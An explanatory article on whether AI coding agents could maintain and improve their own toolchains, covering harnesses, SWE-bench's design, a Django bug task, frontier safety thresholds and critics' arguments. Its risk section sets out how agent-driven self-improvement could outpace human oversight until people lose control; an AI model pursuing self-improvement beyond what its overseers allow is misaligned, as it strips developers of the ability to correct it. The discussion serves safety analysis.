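# AI agents maintaining their own software toolchains, and what coding benchmarks say about it

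## What an AI agent's toolchain is and what maintaining it requires

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, using the results of each step to choose the next. A coding agent, such as Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic, does this to work on computer code. A programmer types a request, and the agent searches the project, edits files and runs tests until it completes the request or gives up.

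An AI agent depends on software outside the model. Programmers use "toolchain" to mean a compiler and its companion programs, but here it means all the software needed to build and run an agent. Human engineers have maintained that software until now. Because most of it is code, and agents have become good at writing code, researchers have begun to ask whether agents could take over the maintenance, and whether they could then improve the toolchain and, through it, themselves. Much of the debate depends on coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with automatic scoring.

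### The layers of the toolchain

The harness, which some researchers call a scaffold, is the part of the toolchain closest to the model. A language model only takes in and produces text, so it needs a harness to act on its replies. Claude Code's harness sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools. If the reply contains a tool call, such as one to open a file or run a command, the harness carries it out and adds the output to the text that the model receives next. This loop repeats until a reply contains no more calls. The harness also controls which actions need the user's permission, and it condenses the record of a long session so that the model can still take it in. A good harness makes a large difference. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that the share of real bug reports GPT-4 resolved in one set ranged from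 2.7 per cent with an early, simple harness to 28.3 per cent with one called CodeR.

The harness is a program that depends on other programs. A runtime executes code written in a particular language; Claude Code runs on Bun, a runtime for JavaScript. A compiler translates source code into instructions for the processor. Packages are ready-made pieces of code, mostly by outside programmers, that a project uses to avoid writing everything from scratch. All these parts must be compatible versions, and finding versions that work together is tedious. In *SWE-bench*, the benchmark most often cited in this debate, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe reading each project's documentation to find out by hand which Python version, packages and installation command every release needed. OpenAI later found that the resulting set-ups were still unreliable enough to make some tests fail regardless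 of the solution's quality.

The toolchain also includes tests and evaluation systems. An ordinary test runs a piece of a program and compares the result with the expected one. An AI company also maintains benchmarks for its models, the software that runs those benchmarks thousands of times, and the graders that score the answers. Faults in these systems can be hard to see. A broken runtime stops the program, but an evaluation with a broken grader may keep running and produce wrong scores, which may lead developers to choose the wrong model or keep a bad change.

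At a deeper level, the toolchain includes the systems that train and serve the model. Training software splits the calculation of a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, across many chips. Serving software runs the finished model for its users. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is the research group Epoch AI's attempt to list the tasks that make up the work of a frontier AI company, modelled on the database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. The list has more than sixty entries, and its "Run" category is mostly upkeep: watching training runs and restoring them when they go wrong, keeping large clusters of machines healthy and busy, and keeping the service stable for users.

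Chips, the network that joins them, and electricity form the bottom layer of the toolchain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how far the company has handed its own development work to its model Claude, says that chip fabrication, the expansion of power grids and the bandwidth between machines could limit AI progress no matter how capable the models are.

An agent with the right permissions could change everything above the hardware, most of it by editing source code or configuration. The exception is the model's weights, which have no lines that a programmer could read and correct. To change them, the agent has to change the training code or the training data and then run the training, which takes chips and time, whereas an edit to the harness takes effect the next time the program starts. Many packages, compilers and operating systems belong to outside projects, whose maintainers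 decide what goes into the official version. An agent can propose a change to such a project or keep a private copy with the change in it. It can also write the software that schedules and monitors the hardware, but it needs somebody to replace a dead chip.

### Kinds of maintenance, and a list of duties

Software engineers classified the types of maintenance long before language models existed. *Chapter 5* of SWEBOK, the guide to the software engineering body of knowledge, covers maintenance and distinguishes four types.

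Corrective maintenance repairs known faults. In one large-scale example from Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in the company's API, the interface through which other programs reach its models. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Adaptive maintenance keeps software usable when its surroundings change, such as when an operating system is upgraded or a package drops a function that other code relied on. Perfective maintenance adds enhancements, improves documentation, or rewrites working code to make it faster or easier to change. Preventive maintenance finds and removes hidden faults before they cause a failure.

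SWEBOK classifies corrective and adaptive maintenance as reactive, and preventive and perfective maintenance as proactive. The distinction matters for agents because reactive work is prompted by a signal, such as a crash or a notice of a new version, while proactive work starts only when someone looks for it. The same chapter cites surveys over the years that put more than 80 per cent of maintenance outside the corrective category, contrary to the common impression that it is mostly bug-fixing. Those surveys cover software in general, and the proportions may well differ for AI systems, but they are a reason for caution about treating bug repair as representative of all maintenance.

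Maintaining an agent's toolchain consists of eight duties, listed here in roughly the order an engineer meets them.

1. Notice a fault. A crash, a slow response, a failing test or a complaint shows that some component has broken or soon will. For preventive work there is no such sign, and the maintainer has to search.
2. Diagnose it. The maintainer reproduces the problem and traces it to a cause. According to SWEBOK, about half of all maintenance effort goes into understanding the software before changing it.
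3. Decide priority. There are always more faults than time. Somebody has to settle which to fix now, which to leave, and which requests to refuse because they amount to a new project. The severity of a problem often decides this.
4. Change the code.
5. Verify the change. The fault should be gone, and nothing that worked before should have stopped working (a regression). Repeating every test on a large system is expensive, and the live system, where a test would be most informative, is usually the one place where engineers cannot run it.
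6. Release it. The new version has to reach the machines and people that use the software.
7. Roll it back. If the release does damage, the maintainer restores an earlier version, which requires having kept one and noticing the damage in time.
8. Keep access and compute. The work needs passwords, permissions, accounts in good standing, money and machine time.

The last of these goes beyond what engineers normally mean by maintenance. The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2022), excludes the operation of software, including backup, recovery and system administration, because the people who run a system normally do those things. That division of labour is sensible for a human team, but an agent maintaining its own toolchain would need to do both jobs, because even perfect code is no use to it on a machine it cannot log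 in to.

An incident at Anthropic shows how a person and an agent can divide these duties. After an ordinary upgrade, training jobs started to crash by the tens of thousands. An engineer gave Claude some pasted text, access to the cluster and little else. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash, reproduced it reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with an estimated two to three days for a person. Claude did the diagnosis and at least part of the verification, while the engineer decided that the incident deserved attention and supplied the access. This is a single case, which the company picked to illustrate its hardest category of task. But diagnosis is the duty on which human maintainers spend the most effort, and the agent did it on a live system in the training layer.

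### Maintaining, improving and building a successor

Self-maintenance means AI agents keep their toolchain working by finding faults, choosing what to fix, changing the code, checking it and releasing it. Self-improvement means they change the toolchain to perform better than before. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same.

An agent that fixes a crash in training software, so that training runs as it did before, is doing maintenance. If the agent rewrites the software to get a better model out of the same chips, and the company then uses that model to run the agent, that is self-improvement, even if people set the goal and designed everything else. Recursive self-improvement would require AI systems to do the whole job of producing the next model, and that model would have to be able to produce the one after it.

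Maintenance and improvement overlap in practice, because software engineers count making working software better as "perfective maintenance". Speeding up a test suite is ordinary upkeep, for example, but it also lets an agent try more ideas in a day. Recursive self-improvement is easier to distinguish, though people argue about who has achieved it. Anthropic defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says this has not happened yet. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus nevertheless called Anthropic's essay a "bait and switch" because the company had shown faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself. By the definitions used here, he is right that these are different. Faster coding under human direction can still be a step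 towards self-improvement, depending on how much of the direction remains human.

For that question Epoch AI has devised a scale, which it applies to each task on its list separately.

| Level | Label | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | People do everything; AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then for looking things up or polishing text |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything |
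| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI numbered the levels from 0 to 5 and acknowledged that its ratings are quite subjective. The label "AL", for automation level, comes from Anthropic's September 2026 index of its own research work, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. Anthropic placed none of the areas it measured at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system at that level would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person. This description nearly matches the first six duties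 on the list above, but it omits rolling back a bad release and keeping access and compute. Even an AL5 rating for research work would therefore not establish whether a system could maintain itself.

The scale rates each task separately, so a toolchain can be at several levels at once. For example, an agent might write a fix at AL5 while a person still decides at AL2 which fixes to attempt. Full self-maintenance requires the top level on every maintenance task.

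Researchers treat the subject as one of catastrophic risk for reasons that correspond to these differences. If agents improve the tools that build AI, progress may speed up. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk to the company's staff, points out that this might happen just when extremely dangerous capabilities are emerging and methods of alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) stop working. Human oversight may weaken at the same time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, treats it as an open question whether oversight can keep pace as AI research accelerates. Anthropic fears that rare misbehaviour in today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. Engineers also have some control over an AI system that breaks down without them. A system that could perform all eight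 duties would weaken that control, though it would still need chips and power that people supply.

### How an issue-resolution benchmark works

SWE-bench tests issue resolution, which means writing a code change that fixes one described problem in an existing codebase. Its material comes from GitHub, the website where many programmers keep and discuss open-source code. Users report bugs or request features in notes called issues. A programmer proposes a solution as a pull request, a set of edits that the project's maintainers accept or reject.

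Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests. For each one, they installed the project as it stood before the change and ran the new tests without the programmer's solution and then with it. They kept a task only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second. They also discarded tasks whose tests called functions that the solution had introduced, because nobody could guess the names. This left 2,294 tasks.

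For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. It answers with a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add. The scoring program then restores the old code, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they show whether the problem is gone. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed before the fix and should still pass, so they catch regressions. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, with no partial credit. The score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

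Most SWE-bench tasks require a small change to a large codebase. In the median task, the issue is 140 words long and the codebase has almost 1,900 files and 400,000 lines, while the original solution changes about 15 lines, usually in one function. One test checks the fix and 51 check for regressions. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding the code to change. Claude 2, the best model in the original experiments, resolved 1.96 per cent of the tasks, but it saw only the files that a simple search program chose. At one common setting, that program found none of the files that needed editing for almost half the tasks. Present-day agents search the codebase themselves, so the main SWE-bench leaderboard compares whole systems, from simple loops to systems that make several attempts and review them. A score there reflects both the model and its harness.

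Some of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI and the benchmark's creators produced a cleaned-up version in 2024, SWE-bench Verified. They hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. The harshest of the three ratings counted, and a 2 or a 3 on either question removed the task. This deliberately strict rule removed 68.3 per cent of the tasks, and the team drew the final 500 from the rest. The developers also estimated that an engineer would need under 15 minutes to fix 196 of the 500 and more than an hour for only 45. GPT-4o, which had resolved 16 per cent of the original set with its best harness, resolved 33.2 per cent of the new one. For the next year and a half, Verified was the version AI companies quoted when they released a model.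 OpenAI then abandoned it, citing faulty tests and signs that models had seen the answers in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

### One task from start to finish

Django, a framework for building websites in Python, supplied 850 of the original 2,294 tasks. The one labelled django-11099 began with a bug report by a user, Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. Django has two small validators that check whether a new username contains only permitted characters, one for plain English letters and one for international alphabets. Both compared the name with this pattern:

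`^[\w.@+-]+$`

The `^` marks the start of the name and the `$` marks the end. The square brackets hold the permitted characters, which are letters, digits, the underscore and four punctuation marks, and the plus sign after them means "one or more of these". In Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text. The validators would therefore accept "joe" followed by an invisible line break as a username, and on most screens that account would look the same as plain "joe". Python's `\Z` matches only at the true end of the text. The reference solution that OpenAI reproduces only replaces `$` with `\Z` in two lines of one file.

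Django's tests for these validators, which Debian's *test_validators.py* preserves in a recent version, check a list of valid names and a list of invalid ones. The invalid names include "trailingnewline" with a line break at the end. The old pattern accepts that name, so the test fails. With `\Z`, the validator raises an error and the test passes. The valid names catch patches that reject too much. For example, a patch that rejected hyphens as well as line breaks would fail on "jean-marc".

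In this task, a model handles only a few of the listed duties. Grosse had already noticed the fault, traced it to the `$` and written a replacement pattern in the report. Django's volunteers had accepted the report and given it normal severity. A reviewer had complained that the tests did not cover a line break at the start of a name, and the patch's author had then checked that `^` was safe there and left it unchanged. The model only had to find the file and change the code, and tests written by people verified the change. Many SWE-bench issues give less detail about the cause, so the model has to diagnose the problem, but in every one a person has already noticed and reported it.

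The same quirk had caused an earlier security flaw in Django. Django's notes on the fix explain that several validators, most seriously the one for email addresses, accepted line breaks because their patterns used `$` instead of `\Z`, which made it possible to inject false headers. *CVE-2015-5144*, an entry in Miggo's vulnerability database, dates the flaw to 2015 and names four affected validators, which do not include the two for usernames. Searching the whole codebase for other patterns ending in `$`, or adding an automatic check against new ones, would have been preventive maintenance. SWE-bench could not have tested for this, because its tasks start from an issue and nobody had yet filed one.

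## The case that coding skill leads to self-maintenance

Fixing a Django bug by replacing two characters, when the bug report already explains what is wrong, is a small part of maintenance. But many people at AI companies see rapid progress on such tasks as a sign that agents will eventually maintain their own toolchains and then improve them. Their argument has four premises.

1. An agent, and most of the machinery that builds and runs it, is code.
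2. Changing that machinery is software engineering.
3. Code gives fast, automatic feedback, so developers can train models on it and select the versions that do best.
4. A better tool makes the next change easier.

If all four hold, a model that becomes good enough at software engineering can work on its own harness, tests and training systems, and each improvement helps with the next. The model needs no special skill for self-improvement, because its toolchain is a codebase like any other.

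### Which premises are facts and which are bets

The first premise is true except for the weights and the hardware. People who hold this view do not consider the weights much of an obstacle, since an agent can retrain the model if somebody gives it the machines.

Only part of the second premise is established. Finding out why a training job crashes takes the same steps as finding out why a website does. But Anthropic divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training run. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Writing and running an experiment is a software task, but choosing one is not obviously software engineering. The rest of the premise is an assumption that models will learn to choose experiments well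 as they get better at coding.

The main reason to expect AI to master software before most other work is that automatic tests can give it feedback on its code. A company can give a model a programming task with hidden tests, let it try many times and run the tests on every attempt. Reinforcement learning, a training method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely, then adjusts the model's weights to favour the attempts that passed. No person has to read the code, so the company can repeat this over a huge number of tasks. By contrast, a person has to judge a business plan, and it may take years to find out whether the plan worked. Developers can also use the same tests to choose between harnesses, by running a benchmark on the old and new versions and keeping the one that scores higher.

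All this works well for code with good tests. The third premise depends on tests capturing enough of what makes a change good. Tests can show that a function returns the right value, but they show little about whether another engineer will understand it next year, and nothing about whether the project needed it.

The fourth premise is the least certain. Good tools help programmers, but self-improvement depends on how much each round of changes adds to the next. Suppose the first round makes an agent 10 per cent faster at improving its tools. If every later round brings half the gain of the one before, the total gain levels off at about 21 per cent. If every round brings another 10 per cent, the agent is more than twice as fast after eight rounds, and it keeps getting faster until something else limits it, such as a shortage of chips. The fact that the tools are code doesn't settle which case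 is more realistic. The easy improvements to a program tend to run out, but developers can also put a stronger model into the same harness every few months.

### From Good's machine to self-editing agents

The idea of machines improving machines is much older than coding agents. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He gave programming no special role in his argument. He also started with a machine that already surpassed humans, so the argument does not cover how the process might start from something weaker.

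Around 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and its risks, proposed a less demanding starting point, a "seed AI" designed to understand, modify and improve its own source code. It could begin less capable than its programmers, as long as it could find some improvements, which would help it find more. Yudkowsky had in mind a program whose intelligence lay in source code it could read. Most of the ability of today's models lies in their weights, so a coding agent could rewrite its entire harness without changing the model inside it.

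Researchers who built self-editing agents in 2025 started with the harness. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, expected the first truly self-improving agents to be coding agents, because agents are made of code. They distinguished their system from three earlier ones. In ADAS, one agent wrote new versions of a second agent but never changed itself. Gödel Agent could alter small parts of its own logic while running but was not a general coding agent. Zelikman and colleagues' system improved itself only on algorithmic puzzles.

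Robeyns and colleagues instead had a single coding agent edit its own program, and the agent's score on a sample of SWE-bench Verified rose. They reasoned that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself, with the gains "hopefully compounding". They did not retrain the model, so their argument supports the four premises for the harness. It applies to the training systems only if the same skill works there too.

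### Why benchmarks became the proxy

Testing self-maintenance directly would mean giving an agent the whole job for months, on systems a company depends on, and seeing what broke. Running a coding benchmark takes far less time and money. Programs grade the work, and anyone with the same tasks, harness and model can repeat the measurement. The tasks in SWE-bench come from real repositories, so a good score seems to be better evidence of practical engineering skill than a good score on programming puzzles. Every model also gets the same tasks, so researchers can compare companies and plot a trend.

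Anthropic relies on several such trends in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Models went from scoring in the low single digits on SWE-bench to saturating it in two years. On CORE-Bench, where an agent has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, they went from about 20 per cent in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. The essay also cites the time horizon, as measured by the research group METR. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. According to the essay, the time horizon used to double every seven months but has been doubling about every four, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours in 2026. Another year at that pace would bring it to 96 hours, or about twelve working days, which fits the essay's forecast that AI could manage tasks lasting weeks in 2027.

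The same essay acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so it uses the company's internal records for that. So even some proponents of this argument treat benchmarks as evidence only for its first step, that models are becoming capable engineers.

Safety policy created further demand for tests of this kind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles its models' most dangerous capabilities. One of its five criteria for the capabilities it tracks most closely is that the company can measure them. The framework also calls for evaluations that can keep up with frequent releases, checked by occasional deeper studies. Automatically graded coding tasks suit both the need for measurement and the pace of releases.

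### Thresholds for automated AI development

In a frontier safety framework, a company names capabilities that could cause severe harm, sets thresholds for them and says what precautions it will take when a model crosses one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each set thresholds for AI that does AI research. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the year of each version.

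| Company and version | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | "High": the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | "Critical": fully automated AI research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works only remotely | The model can dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth of training compute and of the efficiency with which developers use it |
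| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | The system can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost |

OpenAI's framework lists two signs of the Critical level. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. For example, this could mean going from the model o1 to its successor, o3, in four weeks. OpenAI requires stronger security at the High level, and at Critical it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, because new capabilities might appear faster than its oversight could identify the risks.

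These thresholds describe effects on research or the replacement of researchers, not scores on coding benchmarks. Such changes are hard to observe in advance, so the companies have used test scores as early indicators. SWE-bench Verified began partly as one of these. When OpenAI helped produce it in 2024, an earlier version of the Preparedness Framework treated a model's ability to complete software engineering tasks on its own as a key part of "Medium" risk in a category called model autonomy. The 2025 version split up that category and made self-improvement a separate category.

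Anthropic used the benchmark in a similar way. Its policy had a checkpoint below the two thresholds, for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. To judge Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the company set a bar of solving half the SWE-bench Verified problems that reviewers had expected to take more than an hour, and the model fell short. Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from METR that human experts had also attempted. Those tasks are closer to AI development than fixing a Django bug is, but they still have a fixed goal and an automatic score.

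Some of these tests later became too easy for the strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company replaced older measures of self-improvement, including Monorepo-Bench, which was nearing saturation, and OPQA, a question set that included problems that could not be solved under test conditions. The five new tests are all closer to the daily work of an AI company than fixing issues in a Python project.

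The benchmark most relevant to maintenance contains 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of wider research ability, because it often requires searching through a lot of information but no new infrastructure. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05 per cent, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs and is below the score OpenAI treats as an indication of High capability.

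In another test, the agent writes kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a chip, for OpenAI's own hardware. In a third, it has one graphics processor and must shorten the training of a small language model. It is scored on the fraction of the original training time it saves, and the best human solution saves 72.38 per cent. OpenAI cautions that success in this test does not show that an agent can design and run training at frontier scale. In a fourth test, the agent has five hours to turn a raw pretrained model into one that does well on a chosen benchmark. The last test consists of 72 problems in the style of machine-learning competitions.

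OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, rated none of that family's models High for self-improvement. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covered two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. A passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* identifies Astra as the first externally deployed OpenAI model to meet the High threshold, while Sol did not meet it.

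High is a serious level, but its definition compares the model to an assistant. A researcher with an excellent assistant still decides what the assistant works on, and the definition does not require the model to release its own changes, roll them back or keep its own access to machines. OpenAI's thresholds may also change, because *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company would change the framework to reflect the capabilities of future models.

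### The argument that most progress is incremental

Agents could do much of the work of building a better successor without having a single original idea, if Anthropic is right about how AI usually advances. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic argues that research progress at scale depends mostly on how fast a company can run experiments, how many it can run at once and how soon it gets the results.

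The essay illustrates the point with how an engineer's work changes over a career. A new employee is asked to fix a broken export button. A more experienced one is told that the network slows down under heavy load and has to work out how to investigate. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. SWE-bench tasks are like fixing the export button. Anthropic says that Claude can now handle problems like the slow network, where a person supplies the goal but not the method, and that it still has large gaps in judgement when it has to choose the goal.

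The argument has a cautious form and a bolder one. In the cautious form, models never acquire good research judgement, so people spend most of their time setting direction and agents do the rest of the work. The essay puts setting direction at a single-digit percentage of the total work. Each researcher can therefore direct far more work than before, and AI development still accelerates.

How much it accelerates depends on the part that stays with people. The essay cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps nobody has sped up limit the pace of the whole process. In symbols, if agents take over a fraction *p* of the work and do it *s* times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

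1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose people keep 5 per cent of the work and agents do the other 95 per cent ten times faster. The whole job then takes 14.5 per cent of its former time, so it goes about seven times faster. Even infinitely fast agents could not make it go more than twenty times faster. The real limit could be lower, because the work also depends on chips and on how long experiments take. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as agents produced more code.

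In the bolder form of the argument, judgement is another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. In one test the company cites as evidence, newer models more often proposed a better next step than a researcher had taken, but the test used only moments when the researcher's choice had turned out badly. The essay itself says it is unclear whether current training methods and architectures can produce the judgement needed to choose problems.

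The cautious form is easier to defend, and it is enough to support the claim that AI will speed up its own development. Its weakness is that the share of working time spent setting direction doesn't measure the value of that direction, since a bad choice of problem can waste all the engineering that follows. Fast, cheap agents reduce this waste because a team can try several directions and drop the ones that fail. But this helps only where experiments are cheap, and the largest training runs are expensive.

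Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who wrote the essay with Marina Favaro, had already made the bolder claim in May 2026, when he forecast that a model would be able to fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement.

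OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target date for an intermediate step, an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. The company said in September that it had reached its previous goal, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Clark and Pachocki can see models that outsiders cannot, but their employers benefit when investors and customers expect rapid progress. Their forecasts are therefore weaker evidence than a record of work that agents have completed.

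### What the view predicts

It will be clear by 2028 whether the forecasts were right, but researchers can test the premises behind them sooner. If maintaining a toolchain is ordinary software engineering, the models that resolve the most issues should also be the best at keeping a codebase healthy through a long series of changes, and they should increasingly find faults that nobody has reported. If benchmark scores rise but models don't improve at that longer work, issue resolution is a narrower skill than the second premise assumes.

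The third premise implies that training on tests produces code that does more than pass them. As scores rise, maintainers should accept more of the agents' changes, and the accepted code should be no harder to modify later.

The most informative evidence on the fourth premise is what happens after the first few rounds of self-editing. If the premise is true, the gains should continue, carry over to tasks that weren't used to select the new versions, and grow when a stronger model does the editing. An agent that improves quickly and then levels off would look more like the 21 per cent example than like an intelligence explosion. Agents should also be able to repair or replace large parts of the real software they run on, with people specifying less of the work each time.

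Handing most of their coding to agents should give AI companies better models sooner, as well as more code. If they produce several times more code but their models improve no faster, something other than coding is limiting progress, such as computing power, human review or the choice of experiments. The cautious form of the view allows for people to keep choosing the goals, but it requires agents to need less help with the rest. OpenAI provides a starting point for measuring this. In the six months before its September report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that its agents completed successfully.

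## The case that coding scores do not show this

Critics of this argument rarely dispute that models have become good programmers. After Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 per cent on SWE-bench, Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, called the benchmark a reliable proxy for general coding competency. A critic can accept that and still doubt, for two reasons, that agents will soon maintain or improve their own toolchains. Resolving issues, which is what SWE-bench tests, may be only a small part of maintenance. Code may also not be the main limit on AI progress, in which case even a perfect programmer would speed it up only a little.

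### What a benchmark task leaves out

The people who built SWE-bench did five things for the model that a maintainer has to do without help.

Jimenez and colleagues chose the problems in SWE-bench by keeping only changes that a project's maintainers had accepted, so every task calls for a change that someone had already judged worth making and managed to make. Real issue queues also contain duplicates, complaints about intended behaviour and requests that would make the software worse for everyone else. The right response to those is to leave the code alone, but doing so fails every task in SWE-bench.

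The benchmark tasks came with a written description of the problem, which in the Django example included the replacement pattern. A fault in an agent's own toolchain may show up only as a training run that is a little slower than last week's, or an evaluation score that looks slightly too good, and someone has to work out from that what is wrong.

Each SWE-bench task comes with a working environment that is already set up and does not change. Part of a maintainer's job is to keep the environment working as packages and operating systems change.

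In coding benchmarks, the tests that define success are already written. OpenAI later found some of these tests faulty, but even when a test is faulty, the model doesn't have to decide what counts as fixed. A maintainer has to decide that before writing any tests.

Finally, the model's responsibility in a coding benchmark ends when the tests pass. The scoring program records the result, and nobody uses the patched software afterward. A maintainer remains responsible for the change and may learn six months later that it broke somebody else's program.

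The table compares a SWE-bench task with the eight duties of maintaining a toolchain.

| Duty | Who does it in a SWE-bench task | Does the score test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a fault | The user who filed the issue | No |
| Diagnose it | The model, with whatever help the issue gives | Partly |
| Decide priority | The project's maintainers, then the benchmark's builders | No |
| Change the code | The model | Yes |
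| Verify the change | The hidden tests; the model can also run tests of its own | Partly |
| Release it | Nobody | No |
| Roll it back | Nobody | No |
| Keep access and compute | The researchers who run the benchmark | No |

Counting untested duties exaggerates the gap between coding benchmarks and maintenance, because some duties take much more work than others. Maintainers spend about half their effort understanding the software, so even a partial test of diagnosis covers some of the most laborious work. But an agent that can't notice faults, release fixes or undo them needs a person for each of those steps, however well it writes code.

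Software-engineering researchers disagree about what to call the work these benchmarks test. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, describes the newer benchmarks as "a family of realistic software maintenance tasks" that goes well beyond narrow bug-fixing. *LoCoBench* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark, says SWE-bench and its successors focus on bug fixes instead of whole development workflows. Some companies on the leaderboard have acknowledged similar limits. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) cites one of them, Zencoder, which warned that a Python-only test may not represent the variety of real engineering work. The survey's description is fair if maintenance means changing code on request, but it doesn't fit the eight duties that self-maintenance requires.

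### Deciding and delivering

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) extend the point to software work as a whole in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. They divide the work into deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering the result, which includes testing, integration and maintenance. They argue that AI has compressed execution but left the other two stages largely unchanged. Those two stages depend on people who understand the codebase, the business and the users, and who answer for what they ship.

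Their evidence comes partly from how developers spend their time. A 2019 review found that coding took between 9 and 61 per cent of developers' time, depending on the study. A more recent study of 100,000 developers on GitHub found that AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 per cent more releases. Supervising agents also takes effort, and the developer Simon Willison has described being mentally exhausted from it by 11 in the morning.

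The GitHub result is suggestive, but the number of releases is a crude measure of output. Developers with agents may put more into each release, and some of the extra lines may be padding. What agents can do also differs from what people let them do. Narayanan and Kapoor want law and professional norms to keep humans accountable for software, and they expect this to preserve the human share of the work. That may be good policy, but it does not show that an agent could not release its own changes if an AI company stopped checking them.

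### Whether agents can learn the missing duties

Defenders of coding scores can point out that models were once hopeless at issue resolution too. Once researchers built an automatic measure of it, developers could train and select for it, and they may be able to do the same for other duties, which benchmark builders have already started to measure. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes one set, SWE-Bench ProMax, with 170 tasks that require the model to reorganise code without changing its behaviour. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of benchmarks, lists two sets from 2026, SWE-CI and SWE-STEPS, that cover new features and maintenance as well as bugs.

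Internal figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 give this reply some support. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. SWE-bench does not test monitoring, yet agents did it far better than this kind of coding, so the duties missing from the benchmark are not necessarily the hard ones. The comparison is limited, though, because a person had presumably told the agent which run to watch.

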